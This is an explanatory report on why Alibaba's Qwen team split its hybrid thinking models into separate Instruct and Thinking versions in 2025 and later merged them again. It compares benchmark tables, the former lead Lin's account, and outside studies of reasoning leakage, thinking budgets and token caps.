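This probably accounts for much of the gain in mathematics and logic. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, the flagship's score without a think block rose from 37.7 to 95.0, while the April model had reached only 80.3 with full thinking. A model probably couldn't solve such puzzles reliably without writing out intermediate steps. Qwen recommends allowing 16,384 tokens for an Instruct model's output, twice the limit in its example for the April models' non-thinking mode. It doesn't report how long the answers were, so the model cards don't show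 how much of the improvement came from using more tokens.

Reasoning written into an ordinary answer is harder for a program to remove than reasoning in a think block. A user who wants only a label or a number may have to ask for it explicitly, and may then get a less accurate result.

### How outsiders received the models

Lambert and Brand (2025) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#12)* that the decision surprised some people who follow open models. They concluded that training a hybrid isn't worth the difficulty when training two models is so much easier, but the only evidence they offered was Qwen's change of course. They had also heard good reports from people who had informally tried the new Instruct flagship. These reports mattered to them because Qwen had a reputation for chasing benchmarks, and recent papers had found signs of contamination in its base models.

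Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split "a reversal from Qwen 3 in April" and gave the new 30B models a favourite informal test, writing code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. The Instruct model's picture was "cute", with blue sky and green grass. The Thinking model appeared to plan the position of each part carefully, but its picture was a jumble, with a pelican like "a grey snowman". The Thinking model did better when asked for a Space Invaders game, since its version worked. These were single attempts, but they show that more reasoning doesn't always give a better result. Kellogg (2025), a developer, was impressed in *Qwen3-4B Instruct & Thinking* that the 4B models beat the April 30B model on tests of tool use.

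Independent tests support part of Qwen's account. *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the Thinking flagship 80% on GPQA Diamond, against 71% for the April model, almost exactly the gain Qwen reported. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the Thinking model ranked 7th of 128 models at its release. The Instruct model ranked 21st, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)*. It scored 138 on the index, the same as the April flagship, while the Thinking model scored 143. On a test of understanding long stories, the Instruct model scored 53% and the April flagship 68%, even though the Instruct model has a larger context window.

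Epoch AI's figures cast doubt on one of Qwen's most striking results. Qwen reported that the Instruct flagship scored 41.8 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples, up from 4.3 for the April model. Epoch AI lists the new model at 11% on ARC-AGI-1. Qwen's model card doesn't specify which puzzles or settings the team used, and either could explain some of the difference, but the lower figure is safer to rely on. Newer models score much higher than either figure. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, at 87.5%.

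### Lin's account of what went wrong

Lin, Qwen's former lead, gave a much fuller explanation in March 2026 in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Lin wrote that many people on the team began 2025 with a plan more ambitious than what they released. They wanted a single model with adjustable levels of effort that would ideally decide whether to answer at once, think for a while or use a lot of computation. Lin still considers this "the right direction" in concept and sees Qwen3 as a public attempt at it.

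The difficulty, in Lin's view, was mainly the data. People who discuss merging tend to ask whether one set of weights can support both modes and whether the chat template and serving software can switch between them. Those problems are manageable. It is much harder to assemble training examples for two kinds of behaviour that users value for different reasons:

- Users of an Instruct model want short, direct answers in the right format. Many are businesses with large volumes of repetitive work, such as rewriting text, labelling records or extracting fields from documents.
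- Users of a Thinking model want it to spend more tokens on hard problems, explore alternatives and keep a coherent line of reasoning until it reaches a correct answer.

Training a model on examples of thinking can weaken its direct answers, and vice versa. Lin argues that unless developers choose the combined data carefully, the result is usually "mediocre in both directions", with bloated, indecisive thinking and direct answers that are less crisp, less reliable and more expensive. Lin concedes that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merger against the quality and diversity of its data. Separate models let the team work on the problems of each mode without affecting the other.

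Lin also gives a commercial reason. Many customers wanted cheap, fast Instruct models for batch work and had no use for a switch. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, Alibaba charged $2.80 per million output tokens for the Instruct flagship and $8.40 for the Thinking one. At those prices, a 500-token direct answer costs about 0.14 cents in output tokens, while the same answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 8.8 cents, or 63 times as much. But a hybrid with thinking turned off would avoid that expense too, so the commercial argument depends on Lin's claim that merging made the direct answers worse.

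Lin gives no measurements for that claim. Qwen's model cards do offer some support for the other half of the argument, that merging harmed the thinking mode. On five tests, the flagship plays a customer-service agent that has to use tools and follow company rules:

| Test | April, non-thinking | April, thinking | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU1 retail | 65.2 | 54.8 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
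| TAU1 airline | 32.0 | 26.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| TAU2 retail | 64.9 | 40.4 | 74.6 | 71.9 |
| TAU2 airline | 36.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| TAU2 telecom | 24.6 | 21.9 | 32.5 | 45.6 |

In April, turning thinking on made the model worse at all five. In July, the Thinking model beat the Instruct model on three of them. This could be because the hybrid's reasoning had been indecisive and separate training fixed it, or simply because the team gave the new Thinking model more practice with tools.

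The Instruct models fit Lin's account less well. They may reason at length inside their answers, which is an odd choice if customers mainly wanted brevity. The team seems to have wanted these models to score highly on hard problems too, which brings back some of the conflict that the split was meant to remove.

Lin doesn't argue that every laboratory should separate the modes. Lin notes that Anthropic chose an integrated model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek released their own hybrids, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, later in 2025. Lin praises Anthropic for fitting the reasoning to the task, such as planning changes to a codebase or recovering from errors, and takes very long visible reasoning as a sign that a model is reasoning inefficiently.

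Lin cares about whether the merger is "organic". A model that only holds two modes side by side can feel like "two awkwardly stitched personalities". A successfully merged model would offer a smooth range of effort and ideally set the right level itself. Lin sees the effort settings in OpenAI's GPT models as a step towards this. Qwen3's thinking budget could vary the amount of reasoning only by cutting it off from outside the model.

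## Where the two views part and what the tests show

Comparing the April and July models can't show how much the hybrid design hurt performance, because Qwen also changed much of the training. Better evidence comes from testing one model before and after it was trained in the second mode, and from outside researchers who trained both hybrid and specialist models.

### Does merging weaken reasoning?

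The Qwen team tested Qwen3-32B after each of its last three training stages. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these scores for thinking mode:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After thinking mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
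| CounterFactQA (noticing false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The AIME'24 score fell by 2.4 points, 1.9 during fusion and 0.5 during general RL. The LiveCodeBench score fell by 2.7 points, 1.2 during fusion and 1.5 during general RL. Only the fusion losses are evidence against the hybrid design, because a model that always thinks would need some general training too. They are also small, since 1.9 points on AIME'24 is little more than half a question out of 30.

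The second mode may not have caused even those losses. The team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill at hard problems. Fusion added the broader tasks and the direct answers at the same time, so the scores can't separate their effects. The team could have separated them by training a copy of the stage-two model on the same broad tasks, but with reasoning before every answer.

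Fusion also seems to have helped thinking mode in some ways. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose by 5.4 points, although the thinking examples in that stage covered only mathematics, code, logic and science. Only the non-thinking examples gave practice in following instructions, so the skill probably carried over to thinking mode. Separate models would lose that benefit unless the developer trained both on such tasks.

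The flagship's AIME'24 score rose slightly, from 85.1 at the end of reasoning RL to 85.7 in the finished model, though the team may have used different settings for the two tests. If fusion hurt the flagship no more than it hurt the 32B model, it explains little of the 10.8 points that the July Thinking model gained on AIME'25.

Qwen didn't publish specialists trained from the same base and data as its hybrids, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran that experiment on a smaller scale. They took two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuned three versions of each on 80,000 mathematics examples. One version saw only answers with reasoning, one saw only direct answers, and the hybrid saw a mix of five to four. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

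| Base model and test | Thinking specialist | Hybrid, thinking | Non-thinking specialist | Hybrid, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 53.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME'24 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 2.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 85.5 | 72.2 | 21.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME'24 | 40.7 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Wang and colleagues write that the hybrid's thinking mode is nearly identical to the specialist's. That is true of Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, but not of Llama, whose hybrid lost 13 points on MATH-500 and three quarters of its score on AIME'24. The hybrids were at a disadvantage because only about 44,000 of their 80,000 examples contained reasoning, but the Qwen hybrid still lost much less than Llama's, so the loss from merging seems to depend heavily on the base model. With only two base models and no reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show why,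 or whether Qwen3 had a similar loss.

When answering directly, by contrast, the hybrids beat the non-thinking specialists on both tests, which doesn't fit Lin's claim that a poor merger gives mediocre results in both modes. But they did so by writing longer answers. On MATH-500, the Qwen hybrid's "direct" answers averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the specialist's.

### Does the switch turn reasoning off?

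Qwen3 nearly always uses the output format that the switch selects. On ThinkFollow, an in-house test with flags scattered through long conversations, the 32B model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general RL. But the model can still reason in its answer when the think block is empty.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in both modes and compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. They recorded the average length of the answers and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often mark a model reconsidering its work:

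| Test | Tokens, thinking | Tokens, non-thinking | Tokens, Qwen2.5-7B | Such words, thinking | Such words, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 | 83,703 | 646 |
| AIME'24 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 | 12,184 | 184 |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 | 66,152 | 616 |

Qwen2.5-7B produced none of these words. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning leaks into non-thinking mode and that hybrid models only partly separate their two modes. 4,062 tokens is long for a direct answer, which matters to a business that turned thinking off to save money.

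The same figures can also support the hybrid. Turning thinking off removed more than 98% of the "wait" words on every test and shortened answers by 64% to 82%. The 646 left on MATH-500 average at most 1.3 per answer, since the test has 500 problems.

Qwen2.5-7B is also an imperfect baseline. It belongs to an earlier generation, so some of the difference in length may come from newer training rather than the second mode. The sample prompt that Wang and colleagues print asks the model to "reason step by step", so a model that does this in its answer is following instructions. The baseline scores 59.9% on MATH-500 in this comparison but about 75% elsewhere in the same paper, and the Qwen team measured 77.6%. The hybrid's accuracy advantage is therefore probably smaller than it looks here.

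Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, released two months before the paper, would have been a better baseline for the 4B hybrid. Its answers might not have been much shorter, though, since it too can reason within them.

Separate training doesn't prevent the leak either. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, trained separate Instruct and Thinking models from one base. During an early RL run, the Instruct model began to reason in its answers, repeatedly using words such as "wait". Near the end of that run, its answers to mathematics problems contained 7.3 such words on average. The team then reduced the reward for each correct answer in proportion to the number of these words in it, and the average fell to 0.6. Rewarding correct answers to hard problems thus seems enough to produce the behaviour without a second mode. A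 developer could apply the same penalty to a hybrid model's non-thinking mode.

Wang and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to train on reasoning examples first and mix in direct answers afterwards, much as Qwen did. Their headline result is a fall in the length of non-thinking answers on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585. But the old recipe used 80,000 examples and the new one 140,000. Their other runs, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, make it possible to look at the two changes separately:

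| Training order | 80,000 examples | 140,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both modes mixed from the start | 1,086 tokens, 63.2% correct | 776 tokens, 63.9% correct |
| Reasoning first, then both modes | 640 tokens, 51.9% correct | 586 tokens, 63.6% correct |

More data alone shortened the answers to 776 tokens, about 60% of the main reported reduction. The new order alone shortened them more but lowered accuracy by 11 points, and accuracy recovered only with the larger dataset. Using two direct answers for every one with reasoning was a simpler change and worked about as well as adding data. With 80,000 examples, it cut the length to 761 tokens and raised accuracy to 66.8%.

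The new recipe was much less successful outside mathematics. On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, it cut the average non-thinking answer from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 66.3% with only 427 tokens. Much of the old recipe's accuracy apparently came from reasoning that had leaked into its answers, so a switch that fully suppresses reasoning may give users shorter but considerably worse answers.

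### Do limits on thinking work?

Thinking can lower Qwen3's accuracy when the length of its replies is limited. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K and capped the total length of each reply. With a cap of 256 tokens, the model solved 87.5% of the problems without thinking and 18.0% with it. With thinking on, 98.6% of replies hit the cap, usually before the model reached an answer.

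At 512 tokens the scores were 93.1% and 56.9%. Nie and colleagues break the thinking score down into replies that finished and replies that didn't:

$$\text{accuracy} = F\,a_{\text{finished}} + (1-F)\,a_{\text{cut off}}$$

$F$ is the share of replies that finish within the cap, and the two $a$ terms are the accuracies of the finished and unfinished replies. In this test, 37.4% of replies finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. A program that searched the unfinished replies for an answer found the right one in 31.8% of them. That gives $0.374 \times 99.0 + 0.626 \times 31.8 \approx 56.9$. The problems the model finishes quickly are probably the easier ones, so the 99.0% doesn't mean that it would get nearly everything right with a higher cap.

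On GSM8K, thinking mode matched non-thinking mode only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens per problem and non-thinking mode used 153. On the harder MATH-500, thinking mode still scored lower at that cap (54.8% against 68.4%).

Nie and colleagues also argue that the penalty grows with model size. At 512 tokens, thinking lowered the 8B model's score by 36 points and a 27B model's by 77. But the 8B model is from the Qwen3 generation, and the 27B model is from Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. Qwen3.5-9B, only slightly larger than the 8B model, lost 78 points. Longer reasoning in the newer generation explains these results better than size does.

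Nie and colleagues set a single limit on reasoning and answer together, so a long chain of reasoning used up the space for the answer. The same can happen to a developer who sets an ordinary output limit and leaves thinking on. Qwen's thinking budget limits only the reasoning, so these results don't show that thinking budgets fail.

Giving the answer its own tokens helps. In a method that Nie and colleagues call IRIS, the model first tries a problem without thinking. If it doesn't finish, it tries again with thinking, and if that attempt is cut off, a separate non-thinking pass uses the partial reasoning to write the answer. With up to 4,096 tokens for thinking, IRIS solved 74.0% of MATH-500, compared with 71.0% for ordinary thinking with the same cap. The separate answer pass added 12.2 points when the thinking limit was 2,048 tokens but only 2.2 at 4,096, where fewer attempts were cut off.

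IRIS suits a hybrid because one set of weights can do all three steps. An Instruct model could take a Thinking model's partial reasoning as input in the same way, but both models would have to be in memory.

Small models may never stop reasoning without a limit. Kojic and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, with thinking on, never closed the think block on a "non-trivial fraction" of prompts and kept reasoning indefinitely. They don't give the fraction. They solved the problem with a feature of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, that ends the reasoning after a set number of tokens, which they set to 32,000.

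Kojic and colleagues suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own answers, since larger ones stop more reliably. That fits Qwen3's training, in which the small models learned by distillation. But the test settings may also have contributed to the failures to stop. Kojic and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and Qwen's model cards advise against it in thinking mode because it can cause endless repetition.

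### What Qwen did next

Qwen kept the modes separate for a while. Qwen3-Omni, a September 2025 model for text, images, audio and video, came in Instruct and Thinking versions. With Qwen3.5, the team again offered both modes in one model, seven months after separating them. Nie and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the 9B and 27B models with the enable_thinking setting Qwen3 introduced.

Kojic and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B in both modes:

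| Test | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (2025 and 2026) | 58.3 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 89.8 |
| BFCL v4 (using tools) | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| HarmBench (harmful replies, lower is better) | 20.9 | 6.6 |
| XSTest (safe requests answered) | 91.2 | 97.6 |

The gap between the modes is much smaller in Qwen3.5 than in Qwen3. On AIME'25, Qwen3-8B scored 67.3 with thinking and 20.9 without. The gap may have narrowed partly because Qwen3.5's non-thinking mode reasons in its answers, as the 2507 Instruct models do, but Kojic and colleagues don't report how long the answers were.

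The two safety tests compare safety with thinking on and off, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't do. With thinking off, the 9B model gave harmful replies about three times as often and also refused more harmless requests. The gap in harmful replies was smaller for the 4B model (20.3 against 15.9 on HarmBench). Another AI model, GPT-5.2, judged the replies. A developer who turns thinking off to save money may therefore get a less safe model without realising it. These results don't show that merging caused the difference, since there are no separate Qwen3.5 models to compare.

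The next generations developed the hybrid further. Qwen lists "Thinking Preservation" among the highlights of Qwen3.6-27B, from April 2026. According to the model card reproduced in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B*, Qwen3.8-27B, from August, keeps its reasoning from all earlier turns by default, which helps with long agent tasks and lets the model reuse more stored computation in both modes.

Thinking mode is on by default in Qwen3.8-27B, and users can still turn it off with enable_thinking. LM Studio's *Qwen3.8 27B* also lists a "Reasoning Effort" setting. This is closer than Qwen3's thinking budget to the adjustable effort Lin wanted, though the user still has to choose the level.

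The choice can matter a great deal. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash, a hosted model, on puzzles in which three copies of a model have to defuse a bomb together, but one can't hear, one can't speak and one can't see. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of 216 attempts with thinking off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens, and 59.7% with no limit. On this task, then, limited thinking gave only about a quarter of the benefit of unrestricted thinking. The limited teams ran out of time less often than teams with thinking off, but they made slightly more fatal mistakes (109 against 97). Without a limit, fatal mistakes fell to 27.

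Alibaba hasn't put both modes into every model since. The hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max can answer without thinking, but the open weights, released as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, lack a non-thinking mode. Among the open Qwen3.8 models, only smaller ones, such as the 27B, have both modes.
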